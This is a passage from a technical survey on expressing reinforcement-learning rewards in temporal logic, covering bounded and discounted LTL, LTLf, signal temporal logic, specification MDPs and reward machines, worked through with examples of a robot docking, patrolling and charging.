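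The memory required can be large. Rewarding "P exactly n steps ago" requires the agent to know at which of the last n steps P held, which takes 2ⁿ labels. "At most k steps since a request" needs far less memory, because only the most recent request matters and a single counter can track it. Later work returned to formulas about the future. *Language and Semantics* describes a version of LTL with an extra symbol, $, that marks when the agent has just completed the rewarded behaviour.

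Discounting breaks ties that F *dock* leaves open. If the robot earns 1 at its first docking and T is the step at which it docks, its discounted total is the average of γᵀ. For γ = 0.9, that is 0.818 with the quick manoeuvre and 0.083 with the clumsy one. But neither number is the probability of anything the formula mentions, and, as in the hall, discounting can put speed before reliability. (Later work would read such numbers as probabilities of beating a random deadline.)

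### The countdown construction

With a fixed deadline, the reward can exactly equal the satisfaction probability. One example is the goal p U≤k q when p holds and q fails at the start, so the outcome is still open.

1. Add a countdown. The new states are pairs (s, i), where s is a state of the environment and i, from k down to 1, is the number of moves left. The agent starts in (s₀, k).
2. Add two absorbing states, *accepting* and *rejecting*.
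3. Redirect the moves. Suppose that an action taken in (s, i) would lead to s′ in the original environment. If q holds in s′, the agent goes to *accepting*. If q does not hold, and either p fails in s′ or i = 1, it goes to *rejecting*. Otherwise it goes to (s′, i − 1). The probabilities stay as they were.
4. Pay 1 on the move into *accepting* and 0 on every other move, including the later moves from *accepting* to itself. Do not discount.

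For G≤k p, only the third step changes. The agent goes to *rejecting* if p fails in s′, to *accepting* if p holds and i = 1, and otherwise to (s′, i − 1).

**Claim.** For every policy, the expected total reward equals the probability of satisfying p U≤k q.

**Proof.** The countdown depends only on how many moves the agent has made, so every policy for the original environment corresponds to a policy for the new one, with the same probabilities. Fix such a policy and consider one run. If the run satisfies the formula, let j be the first step at which q holds. Then 1 ≤ j ≤ k, and p holds at every step before j. None of the first j − 1 moves leads to *rejecting*, because p holds after each of them and the countdown has not run out. Move j leads to *accepting* and pays 1, and nothing is paid afterwards, so the total is 1. If the run violates the formula, then either q does not hold at any step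 up to k, or p fails at some step before q first holds. Either way the agent enters *rejecting* by move k at the latest, before it could enter *accepting*, and the total is 0. The total reward is therefore 1 on the runs that satisfy the formula and 0 on all others. Its expected value is 1 × Pr(p U≤k q) + 0 × (1 − Pr(p U≤k q)), which is the satisfaction probability. ∎

Discounting would break the first half of the argument, because a success on move j would count for γʲ⁻¹ instead of 1. The proof would still hold if an agent with an unbounded goal earned the same single reward, but the reward would then reproduce all the ties of the unbounded formula, which the countdown removes.

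A fixed deadline also removes the problem of equations with too many solutions. Let Vᵢ(s) be the highest probability of success from state s with i moves left, and let V₀ be 0. Each Vᵢ depends only on Vᵢ₋₁, so a planner can work up from V₀ to a single answer. For the robot outside the dock, v = max(v, 1) becomes Vᵢ = max(Vᵢ₋₁, 1). With one move left, entering is worth 1 and waiting is worth V₀ = 0, so a robot that rejects any action that lowers its probability of success can no longer wait for ever.

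The robot in the hall now has the goal ¬*stairs* U≤20 *dock*. Its best probability of success is V₁ = max(0.8, 0.1) = 0.8 with one move left and V₂ = max(0.8, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.82 with two. With all 20 moves left, it is V₂₀ = 1 − 0.2 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.973, which the robot achieves by creeping until the last move and then rushing. "Always creep" succeeds with probability 0.878 and "always rush" with 0.8. The best policy now depends on how many moves are left, so the countdown belongs in the state.

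### What the deadline does to the robot's choices

With a deadline, a policy's score is the probability that the robot satisfies the formula over the given number of steps. Under G≤100 *safe*, the outer patrol route scores 0.366, the inner one 0.905, and driving over the edge 0. Without the deadline, all three tie. For docking within 10 steps, the quick manoeuvre scores 0.999 and the clumsy one 0.096. The policy with an infinite average docking time has a 1/(n + 1) chance of still being undocked after n steps, so its score is 10/11, or 0.909, which is between the other two.

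A deadline also repairs the goal that combined safety with endless inspections. Suppose the robot must stay safe for 100 steps and visit the landing at least once in each of five periods of 20 steps. Each visit carries a 1 per cent risk of a fall, and the robot is safe elsewhere. It meets the goal with probability 0.99⁵, or 0.951, if it visits once per period, and 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, if it visits twice. The robot therefore does best to inspect exactly once per period.

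How clearly the policies differ depends on the number of steps, k. The gap between the two routes is widest at about 255 steps, where the probability of avoiding a fall is 0.775 on the inner route and 0.077 on the outer. At 10,000 steps the inner route is still better, but its probability is only about 0.00005, and the outer route's is dozens of orders of magnitude smaller. A planner that computes these probabilities exactly would still choose the inner route, but an agent that has to estimate them from trial runs would see a fall in almost every run on either route. For the docking manoeuvres, the gap is widest at 6 steps and close to zero by 1,000.

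The countdown multiplies the number of states by the length of the deadline. A grid with 25 cells and a deadline of 100 steps becomes an MDP with 25 × 100 = 2,500 states, plus the two absorbing ones, and a deadline of 10,000 steps raises the 2,500 to 250,000. If the transition probabilities are known, a planner makes one pass over the 25 cells for each step of the countdown. A learner may treat the same cell with 37 and with 38 moves left as two unrelated states and have to explore both. It can avoid this because the countdown does not affect how the robot moves, so one observed move shows what would have happened with any number of moves left. A random deadline with the same chance of expiring at every step needs no countdown.

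### Plans that end

Planning research came to finite runs for a different reason. A classical plan is a finite list of actions, but an LTL formula is true or false only of an infinite sequence. *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* (Bauer and Haslum, 2010) analysed the usual solution, which treats the plan's last state as though it repeated forever. This suits classical planning, where only the plan's actions change the state.

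Some formulas change their meaning under this reading. "p holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often" becomes impossible to satisfy, because from some point on every state is the same. GF p and FG p, which differ in ordinary LTL on a lamp that blinks for ever, now both mean that p holds in the last state. The patrol goal GF *landing* therefore requires only that the robot's plan end at the landing. Bauer and Haslum prove that formulas equivalent in ordinary LTL remain equivalent, so a planner can rewrite its goals by the usual laws. The converse fails, because FG p ∨ FG q and FG(p ∨ q) become equivalent, though in ordinary LTL a run that alternates for ever between p alone and q alone satisfies only the second.

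The alternative is to let the run stop. "Next p" is then false at the last step, since there is no next step, and a second operator, "weak next", is true there. Bauer and Haslum show that the two readings agree on every formula that contains neither operator, but they can differ sharply on the rest. For example, a formula might say that whenever p holds, q must hold at the next step, and whenever q holds, p must hold at the next step. If the run stops, p and q can never hold, because each would require a further step. If the last state repeats, a run with a single state in which both hold satisfies the formula.

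A stricter reading, used in monitoring running programs, counts a formula as true only if every possible continuation of the run would satisfy it. Under this reading, no finite plan could achieve G *safe* unless the planner also knew that the system could not become unsafe afterwards.

In 2013, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi gave linear temporal logic over finite runs its now standard form, called LTLf. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) describes LTLf as the basis of most current work that states rewards in logic. LTLf is appealing partly because each formula translates into an automaton that accepts a run if the run ends in an accepting state, so there is no need to check which states it visits infinitely often. The product of the automaton and the environment is then an ordinary MDP.

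A finite run may still have no fixed limit on its length. If the agent decides when the run ends, it can satisfy G *safe* by stopping at once, and F *dock* still has probability 1 for both the quick and the clumsy manoeuvre, provided the robot keeps trying until it docks. If the environment ends every run after N steps, F *dock* means F≤N *dock*, whether or not the designer meant N to be part of the task. Learning agents usually train in episodes with a step limit, so the training set-up can add a deadline to a formula that has none. The limit can also change which policy is better. For ¬*stairs* U *dock*, "always rush" succeeds with probability 0.8 and "always creep" with probability 1 − 0.9ᴺ, so rushing is better in episodes of 15 steps but creeping is better in episodes of 16.

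Some planning languages have explicit deadlines. PDDL3, an extension of the standard language for describing planning problems, has a constraint "within n", which Bauer and Haslum expand into "p, or X p, or XX p", and so on up to n X's.

### From true or false to how nearly

With the countdown, an agent receives a single reward when it succeeds and no indication of how close a failed attempt came. An agent that starts with random actions may go through thousands of episodes without any reward. Much of the recent work on finite and bounded formulas is meant to provide better feedback.

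Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, generate rewards throughout a run using a quantitative version of LTLf, in which formulas take numerical values. Olivieri and colleagues keep rewards that depend on whether formulas are true or false, but allow arithmetic inside the formulas. A warehouse robot's subgoal can require the robot to be within a certain radius of a shelf and the object there to have the number H123 and weigh less than 10. Because the goal consists of numbers, the learner can replay an episode as though a place it reached by accident had been the target, a technique called hindsight experience replay. Olivieri and colleagues combine this with the other kind of replay, which reinterprets the same move at each stage of the task. They report that on continuous control tasks the combination appears to improve on replay across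 stages alone.

Signal temporal logic (STL), which dates from 2004, applies time-bounded operators such as F[0,30] to inequalities over real-valued measurements, such as 6 − x ≥ 0. Besides being true or false, a formula has a *robustness*. For an inequality, this is the amount by which it holds, here 6 − x. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over the interval and "eventually" the largest. If a robot has to keep its position x between −6 and 6, and x ranges from −4 to 5 during the run, the robustness is 1, the closest x comes to either limit. A run satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative.

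When robustness is the reward, maximising its average can favour a policy that satisfies the formula less often. Suppose one policy always satisfies the formula with a robustness of 0.1, and another has a robustness of 1 in 40 per cent of runs and −0.2 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.28, but violates the formula in 60 per cent of runs. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) raise this objection in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* and make the satisfaction probability their main objective.

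Robustness also depends on the past. The worst moment so far sets the value of an "always" formula, and the present state may not reveal it. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) therefore use only STL formulas with short horizons during training. They evaluate each formula over a sliding window of recent observations and use it as an event that moves a reward machine from one stage of the task to the next. They use formulas about a whole episode only to assess the trained agent, because the value of such formulas is often uncertain until the episode ends.

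Bozkurt and colleagues aim to cover the whole language by giving the agent clocks. For the requirement "whenever the robot arm visits a target, it returns to the centre within 30 steps", each visit creates a new memory entry whose clock starts at 0. The entry moves to an accepting absorbing state if the arm returns in time, and to a rejecting one if the clock passes 30 first. The entries share a total weight of 1. At each step the agent earns a small reward r for the weight in accepting states, and future rewards are multiplied by 1 − r there and 1 − r² elsewhere. They prove that a policy with an expected return of 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1.

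That guarantee applies only to policies with a return of 1, which, according to its proof, requires the full reward at every step. An open obligation, such as the return to the centre while the arm is still on its way, gives no reward until the arm fulfils it. A policy that meets every deadline but takes a few steps to do so therefore has a return below 1, so the guarantee does not cover it. The countdown's undiscounted reward does not have this limitation, but it covers only formulas with a fixed horizon.

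The experiments cover five simulated environments: a cart with a pole, three robot arms and a robotic hand. In each, the agent had to bring a position above 3 and later below −3, and keep it between −6 and 6 throughout an episode of up to 500 steps. A harder version added the return to the centre within 30 steps. The comparison agents used either the last 5, 50 or 500 observations or a recurrent neural network, which learns what to remember, and their reward was robustness. On the easier task, the agents with reward machines quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and beat the comparison agents in every environment except one robot arm, where the comparison agents were competitive. On the harder task, the comparison agents did much worse, while the agents with clocks satisfied the formula in all or nearly all runs. Because the two groups differed in their rewards as well as their memory,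 the results do not show how much the clocks alone contributed.

The memory held at most 50 entries. When it was full, the agent permanently lost the weight of any new entry, as if it had already missed that entry's deadline.

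## 2003 to 2023: random deadlines and discounted formulas

With a fixed deadline of 20 steps, docking at step 20 counts as much as docking at step 1, but docking at step 21 counts for nothing. Discounting avoids this cutoff by giving a formula a value between 0 and 1 that falls gradually as success comes later. In *Discounting the future in systems theory* (2003), de Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar brought the idea from economics into the study of systems that never halt. They argue that a possible bug in the far future should trouble an engineer less than a possible bug today, and show that under discounting a small change to a system changes its properties only slightly.

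*Quantitative Verification and Control via the Mu-Calculus* (de Alfaro, 2003) gives a run the value αᵏ if it reaches its target after k steps, and 1 − αᵏ if it stays safe for k steps, where α is a discount factor. With α = 0.9, docking after 5 steps is worth 0.59, and falling after 5 safe steps is worth 0.41. Goals such as GF p have no equally obvious rule. One could discount by the time to the first visit to p, the number of visits, or the time to the second visit.

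Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, added discounting to the full language of LTL. They found bounded operators too crude, because any set of deadlines divides the future into finitely many zones, while the difference between near and far is gradual. They introduced a discounted until operator, U_η, where η can be any function of the step number that falls strictly towards 0, such as λⁱ or 1/(i + 1). The ordinary operators remain available, so a designer can write G(*request* → F_η *response*) with an undiscounted G, and the slowest response on a run determines the run's value. For λⁱ, checking whether every run of a system has at least a given value is PSPACE-complete, the same complexity as for plain LTL. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) extends the approach to several agents with their own strategies.

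Almagor and colleagues define a system's value as the value of its worst run, which doesn't suit an agent in a stochastic environment. The creeping robot can stay in the hall for any number of steps, so its worst-case value for docking is 0, the same as for a robot that never tries to dock. Ranking policies in an MDP requires some kind of average over runs.

Geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues published in 2017, gives each temporal operator a random deadline and scores a policy by the probability that the formula comes true in time. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) traces the proposal to Littman's work from 2015. Littman and colleagues motivated the logic with one example against rewards and one against plain LTL.

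### A penalty that cannot be large enough

In the first example, an agent has to reach a goal g without entering a bad state b. Action a₁ takes it through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action a₂ takes it to the goal without passing through a bad state with probability 1 − p, but with probability p it takes the agent to another bad state, where it stays forever. The formula ¬b U g has probability 0 under a₁ and 1 − p under a₂, so a₂ is the right choice for every p below 1.

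Suppose a designer tries to get this behaviour from rewards, with a discount factor of 0.8, a single reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of r for each step in a bad state. The discounted totals are

- for a₁: −0.8r + 0.64;
- for a₂: −0.8pr(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) + 0.64(1 − p) = −4pr + 0.64(1 − p).

The second total is larger exactly when

r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

If the slip chance p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. If p is 0.19, the penalty must exceed 3.04. If p is 0.2 or more, the left side is zero or negative for every positive r, so no penalty works. At p = 0.3, the only solutions are values of r below −0.48, which would reward the agent for entering bad states.

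A heavier penalty doesn't help because it applies to both actions. The agent incurs it once for certain under a₁, and under a₂ it incurs the equivalent of five penalties with probability p. With a general discount factor γ, staying in a bad state for ever is equivalent to 1/(1 − γ) penalties, so the designer's problem becomes insoluble once p reaches 1 − γ. This threshold falls as γ rises, and at γ = 0.99 a slip chance of 1 per cent is enough.

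Littman and colleagues admit that the example is "perhaps a bit contrived", though they say they have seen the same effect in large and natural environments. The example rules out a reward that depends only on the environment's state. Adding memory, as a product MDP does, removes the problem. Geometric LTL also produces a reward function, but its advantage is that the memory comes from the formula and the designer doesn't have to choose r.

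### A risk of zero and a risk of almost zero

The second example explains why the paper doesn't use plain LTL. An agent is in a good state and wants to stay there, so its goal is G g. Each of two actions keeps it there with some probability and otherwise sends it to a bad state. If the first action keeps it there with probability exactly 1 and the second with probability 0.999999, always choosing the first satisfies the goal with probability 1, and always choosing the second satisfies it with probability 0. Swapping the two actions' probabilities reverses this result, so changing each by one millionth turns the best policy into the worst.

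Discounted rewards don't behave this way. Littman and colleagues cite the Simulation Lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 1998. It guarantees that an agent that plans in a sufficiently accurate model can do nearly as well as possible in the real environment. No such guarantee holds for G g unless the model is exact.

An agent cannot reach perfection by collecting data either. Suppose it tries an action a million times and never leaves the good state. The true risk might be zero, but a risk of one in ten million would give the same result with a probability of about 0.90. Verification researchers had already met this difficulty because models of real systems are never exact. *Model Checking Discounted Temporal Properties* (2003) calls two-valued temporal logic "fragile" for this reason.

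### A clock that can expire at any step

A random deadline works like a clock that is tested at every step. The clock keeps running with probability c, the continuation probability, and otherwise expires. It survives n tests with probability cⁿ and expires on average at test number 1/(1 − c), which is the tenth for c = 0.9 and the hundredth for c = 0.99. F_c p means that p holds at some step before the clock expires, G_c p means that p holds at every step before the clock expires, and p U_c q means that q holds at some step before the clock expires and p holds until q does.

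Littman and colleagues write μ instead of c. In their text, μ is the chance that the clock continues, but in their tables it is the chance that the clock expires. Below, c is always the chance of continuing. They also write that maximising the until formula leads the agent to choose a₁ in the penalty example, although their argument requires a₂.

The clock's chance of surviving the next test is c however long it has been running, so the agent doesn't need to track how much time has passed. With a random deadline, a grid of 25 cells has 25 undecided states, compared with 2,500 for a countdown from 100.

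### Specification MDPs

To plan for such a formula, Littman and colleagues translate it into a small MDP of its own, the *specification MDP*. It has an initial state, an accepting state, a rejecting state and sometimes intermediate states. The translation starts from the innermost parts of the formula.

- For a proposition p, the machine reads one state of the run. It accepts if p holds there and rejects if not.
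- For ¬φ, take the machine for φ and exchange accepting and rejecting.
- For φ ∧ ψ, run both machines side by side. The combination rejects as soon as either of them rejects, and accepts once both have accepted. ("Or" follows from "not" and "and".)
- For F_c φ and G_c φ, run the machine for φ and add a clock, as in the table.

| At this step, the machine for φ… | F_c φ | G_c φ |
|---|---|---|
| accepts | accept | start φ again with probability c, otherwise accept |
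| rejects | start φ again with probability c, otherwise reject | reject |
| is still undecided | go on with probability c, otherwise reject | go on with probability c, otherwise accept |

If the clock expires, "eventually" fails and "always" succeeds. For the remaining operator, φ U_c ψ, the machines for φ and ψ run together under one clock. The combined machine accepts as soon as ψ's machine accepts, even if φ's machine rejects at the same step, and it rejects if φ's machine rejects before that. Otherwise it continues with probability c, restarting either machine if it has finished, and rejects with probability 1 − c.

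For the robot's goal ¬*stairs* U_c *dock*, this gives the three-state automaton from the dock example with one change. When the robot is neither at the dock nor on the stairs, the automaton stays in *pending* with probability c and moves to *rejecting* with probability 1 − c, instead of always staying in *pending*.

The last step combines the specification MDP with the environment in the usual product MDP. Accepting and rejecting states become absorbing, and the agent earns a single reward of 1 on acceptance, so the expected reward is the satisfaction probability, as with the countdown. A run reaches one of these states with probability 1 because the clock eventually expires.

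In the hall, *rush* still succeeds with probability 0.8, but *creep* now leaves the matter open with probability 0.9c instead of 0.9. If v is the best achievable probability,

v = max(0.8, 0.1 + 0.9cv).

Creeping for as long as necessary has a value of 0.1/(1 − 0.9c), which is 0.526 at c = 0.9 and 0.917 at c = 0.99. The robot should therefore rush under the shorter deadline and creep under the longer one, switching at c ≈ 0.972, an average deadline of 36 steps. With a fixed deadline of 20 steps, the best policy was to creep until the last move and then rush. With a random deadline, the robot can't tell in advance which move will be its last, so the action that is best at the start remains best for as long as it is in the hall.

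The same specification also resolves the penalty example. Action a₁ scores 0, and a₂ scores 1 − p times the chance that the clock does not run out during the trip, so a₂ scores higher for any p below 1 and c above 0. But the formula is independent of the environment here only because a₁ has no chance of success. In the hall, both actions can succeed, so the designer has to take the building's distances into account when choosing c.

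### Scores for patrolling and docking

Let the robot start in a safe place with the goal G_c *safe*, and let e be its risk of a fall at each move. The starting state counts as the first step. With probability 1 − c the clock expires there and the robot has succeeded. Otherwise it moves, and with probability 1 − e it is safe again and in the same situation as before. Its chance of success V therefore satisfies

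V = (1 − c) + c(1 − e)V, so V = (1 − c)/(1 − c(1 − e)).

At c = 0.99, this is 0.503 for the outer patrol route (e = 0.01) and 0.910 for the inner one (e = 0.001). Driving straight over the edge scores 0.01, the chance that the clock expires before the robot has moved.

The jump at zero risk has disappeared. At e = 0 the value is 1, and as e increases the value falls smoothly, at a rate of at most c/(1 − c). At c = 0.99 the rate is at most 99, so a model that misjudges the risk by one in a million misjudges the value by less than 0.0001. Littman and colleagues print the formula with 1 − c + e in the denominator, where the derivation gives 1 − c + ce. The slip hardly matters, since the outer route would score 0.500 instead of 0.503. They also state a looser limit on the sensitivity, 1/(1 − c)². Either way the sensitivity grows without limit as c approaches 1, and with an average deadline of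 a million steps, errors of one in a million matter again. (A later theorem, in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), covers any objective whose value on a run a program can compute to any desired accuracy.)

For F_c *dock*, suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability q and that the first test of the clock comes after the first attempt. The chance of success W satisfies

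W = q + (1 − q)cW, so W = q/(1 − c(1 − q)).

With c = 0.9 this is 0.909 for the quick manoeuvre and 0.092 for the clumsy one. If the clock is also tested in the starting state, as in the calculation for G_c *safe*, both numbers are multiplied by c, giving 0.818 and 0.083. These two products equal the discounted totals that the robot earned for its first docking with γ = 0.9. Discounting a single reward is equivalent to imposing a random deadline on it, because a run that docks at step T earns the discounted reward γᵀ, which for γ = c is also the chance that the clock is still running at step T.

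A deadline of the same average length can still give different scores depending on whether it is fixed or random.

| Policy | Fixed deadline | Random deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Outer patrol route (100 steps) | 0.366 | 0.503 |
| Inner patrol route (100 steps) | 0.905 | 0.910 |
| Quick docking (10 steps) | 0.999 | 0.909 |
| Clumsy docking (10 steps) | 0.096 | 0.092 |

A random deadline often comes early. At c = 0.99, half of all clocks expire within 69 tests. Early expiry helps a robot on the dangerous route, because it may not have to survive for long, but it is the main way the robot with the quick manoeuvre fails. The policy with an infinite average docking time scores 0.827, again between the other two.

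### Two grid worlds

Littman and colleagues tried the construction on two grids of 25 coloured cells. The agent moves north, south, east or west, with a 2 per cent chance of slipping in one of the other directions. Its goal is

(¬*blue* U_c *red*) ∧ F_c(*red* ∧ F_c *green*),

which means that it must reach a red cell without touching a blue one and, having reached red, go on to green. Combining either grid with the specification MDP produced 98 states.

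In the first grid, the best policy went to red and then to green, staying away from cells where a slip could ruin the task. The second grid had an incomplete wall of blue cells between red and green. The agent went round the wall to reach red, then walked straight through it to reach green, because the "until" forbids blue only before red. Littman and colleagues point out that this would be hard to specify with ordinary rewards. Red and green would both need a positive reward, and the agent might sensibly stop at either.

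In both grids, a planner solved the combined MDP with full access to it. The experiments confirm that the translation produces sensible behaviour for this formula, but they don't test whether an agent could learn that behaviour from experience.

### Clocks inside clocks

The grid formula contains three operators, each with its own clock, and two of the clocks are running at any moment. The outer "eventually" clock runs throughout, alongside the "until" clock before the agent reaches red and the inner "eventually" clock afterwards. If the agent needs r steps to reach red and n more to reach green, its chance of finishing before any clock expires is c²⁽ʳ⁺ⁿ⁾, or about 0.67 for a trip of 20 steps at c = 0.99. If only the inner clock expires on the way to green, then under the table's rules, the agent has to look for red again.

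None of this does much harm to a sequence of errands, but nesting "always" inside "eventually" has a stranger result. Take F_c G_c p and a run on which p holds at every step from the beginning. The run satisfies FG p and even G p, so one would expect a score of 1. Under the table's rules, however, F succeeds only when the machine for G_c p accepts, and that machine accepts only when its own clock expires. Until then F's clock is running too. At each step, G's clock expires with probability 1 − c and the run succeeds. Otherwise F's clock has to survive as well, with probability c, and the next step is the same again. The score satisfies

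V = (1 − c) + c²V, so V = 1/(1 + c).

This is 0.526 at c = 0.9 and approaches one half as c approaches 1. Even with very long deadlines, a perfect run therefore scores only slightly above one half, because its success depends on which of two random deadlines with the same distribution expires first. Patrols have the opposite problem, since a robot that never visits the landing still scores 0.474 under G_c F_c *landing* with c = 0.9.

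A designer can reduce the effect by giving the outer operator a much longer expected deadline. With 0.999 for F and 0.9 for G, the perfect run scores 0.991. But the verbal definition of the operators doesn't suggest that this should be necessary, because "G_c p holds at some step before the deadline" is true of the perfect run from step 0, whatever G's own deadline is. The definition also leaves open whether F_c p inside a G should draw a new deadline at every step, as the meaning of G in plain LTL would suggest. The translation runs only one copy of the inner formula at a time. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, object to geometric LTL on these grounds, calling its semantics for nested operators unclear.

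### Discounted LTL

Alur and colleagues adapted to MDPs the earlier logic of Almagor and colleagues, in which every formula has a definite value on every run. In their version, every temporal operator, including "next", has a discount factor λ below 1, and the discounting is always exponential. "Not" turns a value x into 1 − x, "or" takes the larger of two values, and "and" takes the smaller. A policy's score is the formula's average value over its runs.

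The two logics agree on a single operator. If p first holds at step n, F_λ p has the value λⁿ, and if p first fails at step n, G_λ p has the value 1 − λⁿ. These are the probabilities of success under a random deadline with c = λ, if the clock starts in the first state. The logics differ when operators are combined. Suppose p first holds at step n and q first fails at step m. In geometric LTL, F p ∧ G q has two independent clocks, so its probability is the product λⁿ(1 − λᵐ). In discounted LTL, its value is the smaller of λⁿ and 1 − λᵐ. Discounted LTL also has no race between clocks when operators are nested. If p holds for m steps in a row from step n, this block gives F G p the value λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ), where λ₁ belongs to F and λ₂ to G, and the run takes the highest value among its blocks. If p always holds, the value is 1.

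Such values are grades, and a designer can't always read them as probabilities. An example from the paper is G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p, which requires the agent to keep p true forever and also to make it false. No run can satisfy the undiscounted formula. If the agent keeps p true for k steps and then makes it false for good, the discounted value is the smaller of 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ. This value peaks at about 0.5, when the two are equal, so the agent should make p false after 69 steps for λ = 0.99 and after 693 for λ = 0.999. With two random clocks the best moment would be the same, but the score would be about 0.25. The agent has to count the steps, so the memory it needs grows as λ approaches 1.

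With two different discount factors, no finite memory may be enough. Suppose a robot waits for a charger to become free, which takes a random number of steps k₀. It then charges for as many steps as it likes, k₁, and finally makes a delivery. The goal is F_λ₁ G_λ₂ *charging* ∧ F_λ₂ *delivered*, with λ₁ smaller than λ₂. The value of a run is the smaller of

λ₁^k₀ (1 − λ₂^k₁) and λ₂^(k₀ + k₁).

More charging raises the first number and lowers the second, so the robot should stop when they are about equal. The longer it has waited, the longer it should charge, because waiting reduces the first number faster than the second. With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, it should charge for about 74 steps after waiting one step, 127 after waiting 10 and 203 after waiting 20. To act optimally, the robot has to remember how long it waited, and since the wait can have any length, this takes unlimited memory. With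 plain LTL, some policy with finite memory is always optimal.

Finite memory is enough for a near-optimal policy, and Alur and colleagues use this to prove that an agent can learn one. They give a PAC guarantee, meaning that the number of samples the agent needs is known in advance and doesn't depend on the environment's transition probabilities. Their algorithm picks T large enough that nothing after step T can change the formula's value by more than ε. If λ is the largest discount factor, T ≥ log ε/log λ is enough, which gives 459 steps for ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.99. The algorithm then unrolls the environment for T steps, stores the complete history of labels in the state, and gives the formula's value as a reward at the end. Even with one proposition, there can be 2ᵀ different histories, so the algorithm shows that learning is possible but is impractical for long deadlines.

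If all the discount factors have the same value λ, there is a far more practical method. Alur and colleagues show how to build a reward machine whose discounted total reward equals the formula's value on every run. All rewards lie between 0 and 1 − λ. A machine that gives a reward of 1 − λ at every step forever has a discounted total of 1, since (1 − λ)(1 + λ + λ² + …) = 1.

- For p, the machine checks the first state. If p holds there it pays 1 − λ at every step for ever, and if not it pays nothing.
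- For ¬φ, replace every reward x by (1 − λ) − x. If the old total was V, the new one is 1 − V.
- For X_λ φ, pay nothing at the first step and then start the machine for φ. The delay multiplies its total by λ.
- For φ ∨ ψ, run both machines and pay so that the total so far always equals the larger of their two totals. To do this, the machine stores the difference between the totals, divided by λⁿ after n steps. Once this number reaches 1 in either direction, the machine that is behind can't catch up, because all its future rewards are worth at most λⁿ. From then on the combination follows the leader alone.
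- F_λ φ is the endless disjunction φ ∨ X_λ φ ∨ X_λ X_λ φ ∨ …, so a new copy of φ's machine starts at each step, and copies drop out once they can no longer win. "Until" uses the same idea with smaller and larger values nested.

The simplest cases resemble ordinary rewards. The total for G_λ p is that of a machine that gives a reward of 1 − λ at each step until p first fails. The total for F_λ p is that of a machine that gives no reward until p first holds and 1 − λ at every step from then on.

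Alur and colleagues prove that the stored differences can take only finitely many values, without which the construction would be useless. Whenever one of these machines goes round a loop, it gives the same reward at every step, either 0 or 1 − λ, so the competing totals either stay tied or separate until one has won. Once the reward machine exists, the agent can use any standard algorithm for discounted rewards on the product of the machine and the environment, and some finite-memory policy is optimal.

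The proof depends on comparing totals that shrink at the same rate. The charging example shows that no finite machine is sufficient in general when the discount factors differ. Alur and colleagues list computing an optimal policy for such formulas as an open problem, even for an agent that knows every transition probability.

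## 2014 to 2024: rewards that approach the unbounded formula in the limit

Geometric LTL and discounted LTL make the discount factor part of the task. Littman and colleagues build it into the specification MDP, so changing it changes the goal. Other researchers wanted an agent to maximise the probability of satisfying an ordinary LTL formula, with no deadline, using standard algorithms for discounted reward. For them the discount factor is only a tool, and it has to be close enough to 1 that the best policy for the reward is also best for the formula.

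How close γ must be to 1 depends on the environment, even for F *dock*. Suppose the robot earns a single reward of 1 when it reaches the dock, which is absorbing. A short route takes 5 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9, but otherwise leaves the robot permanently stuck. A long route takes 20 steps and always succeeds. The long route is better under the formula because it satisfies F *dock* with probability 1 rather than 0.9. With γ = 0.99, however, the short route is worth 0.9 × 0.99⁵ = 0.856 and the long one 0.99²⁰ = 0.818, so the agent takes the short one. It takes the long route only if γ²⁰ > 0.9γ⁵, which means γ¹⁵ > 0.9, or γ above about 0.993.

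In general, if the certain route is d steps longer than a route that succeeds with probability p, γ must exceed p^(1/d). If the short route succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the threshold rises to 0.9993. If it succeeds 90 per cent of the time but saves 1,500 steps, the threshold is 0.99993. Every finite environment has a threshold below 1, but no single γ below 1 is high enough for all environments. Setting γ to exactly 1 makes the values exact, but the problem of the robot waiting outside the dock returns.

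### Rewards on Rabin states

A goal such as GF p is never completed at any particular step, so the agent cannot be rewarded for completing it. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) bases rewards on the formula's Rabin automaton. For each pair (A, R), the agent receives a positive reward in the product states it should visit infinitely often (A), a penalty in those it should visit only finitely often (R), and nothing elsewhere. If the automaton has several pairs, the agent learns one policy for each, and the method then checks which of the resulting Markov chains satisfy the formula with probability 1.

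Their theorem covers formulas that some policy satisfies with probability 1. They claim that, for at least one pair, every reward-maximising policy also satisfies the formula with probability 1 if the discount factor is high enough and the penalty is heavy enough. When no policy can satisfy the formula with probability 1, they conjecture that the method maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

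They tested the method on two problems. In the first, an agent in a grid of 25 cells had to visit two regions repeatedly and never enter a third. With rewards of 500 and −500 and γ = 0.98, it learned a satisfying policy in 600 trials of 200 steps. The second problem was to control a pair of traffic lights, with 11,840 product states. Queues on two of the roads eventually had to stay below 30 vehicles, queues on two others had to be short infinitely often, and one light had to stay red for at least three steps after each change. A controller computed from an approximate traffic model did not fully satisfy the formula, but after further learning on the true model it often did.

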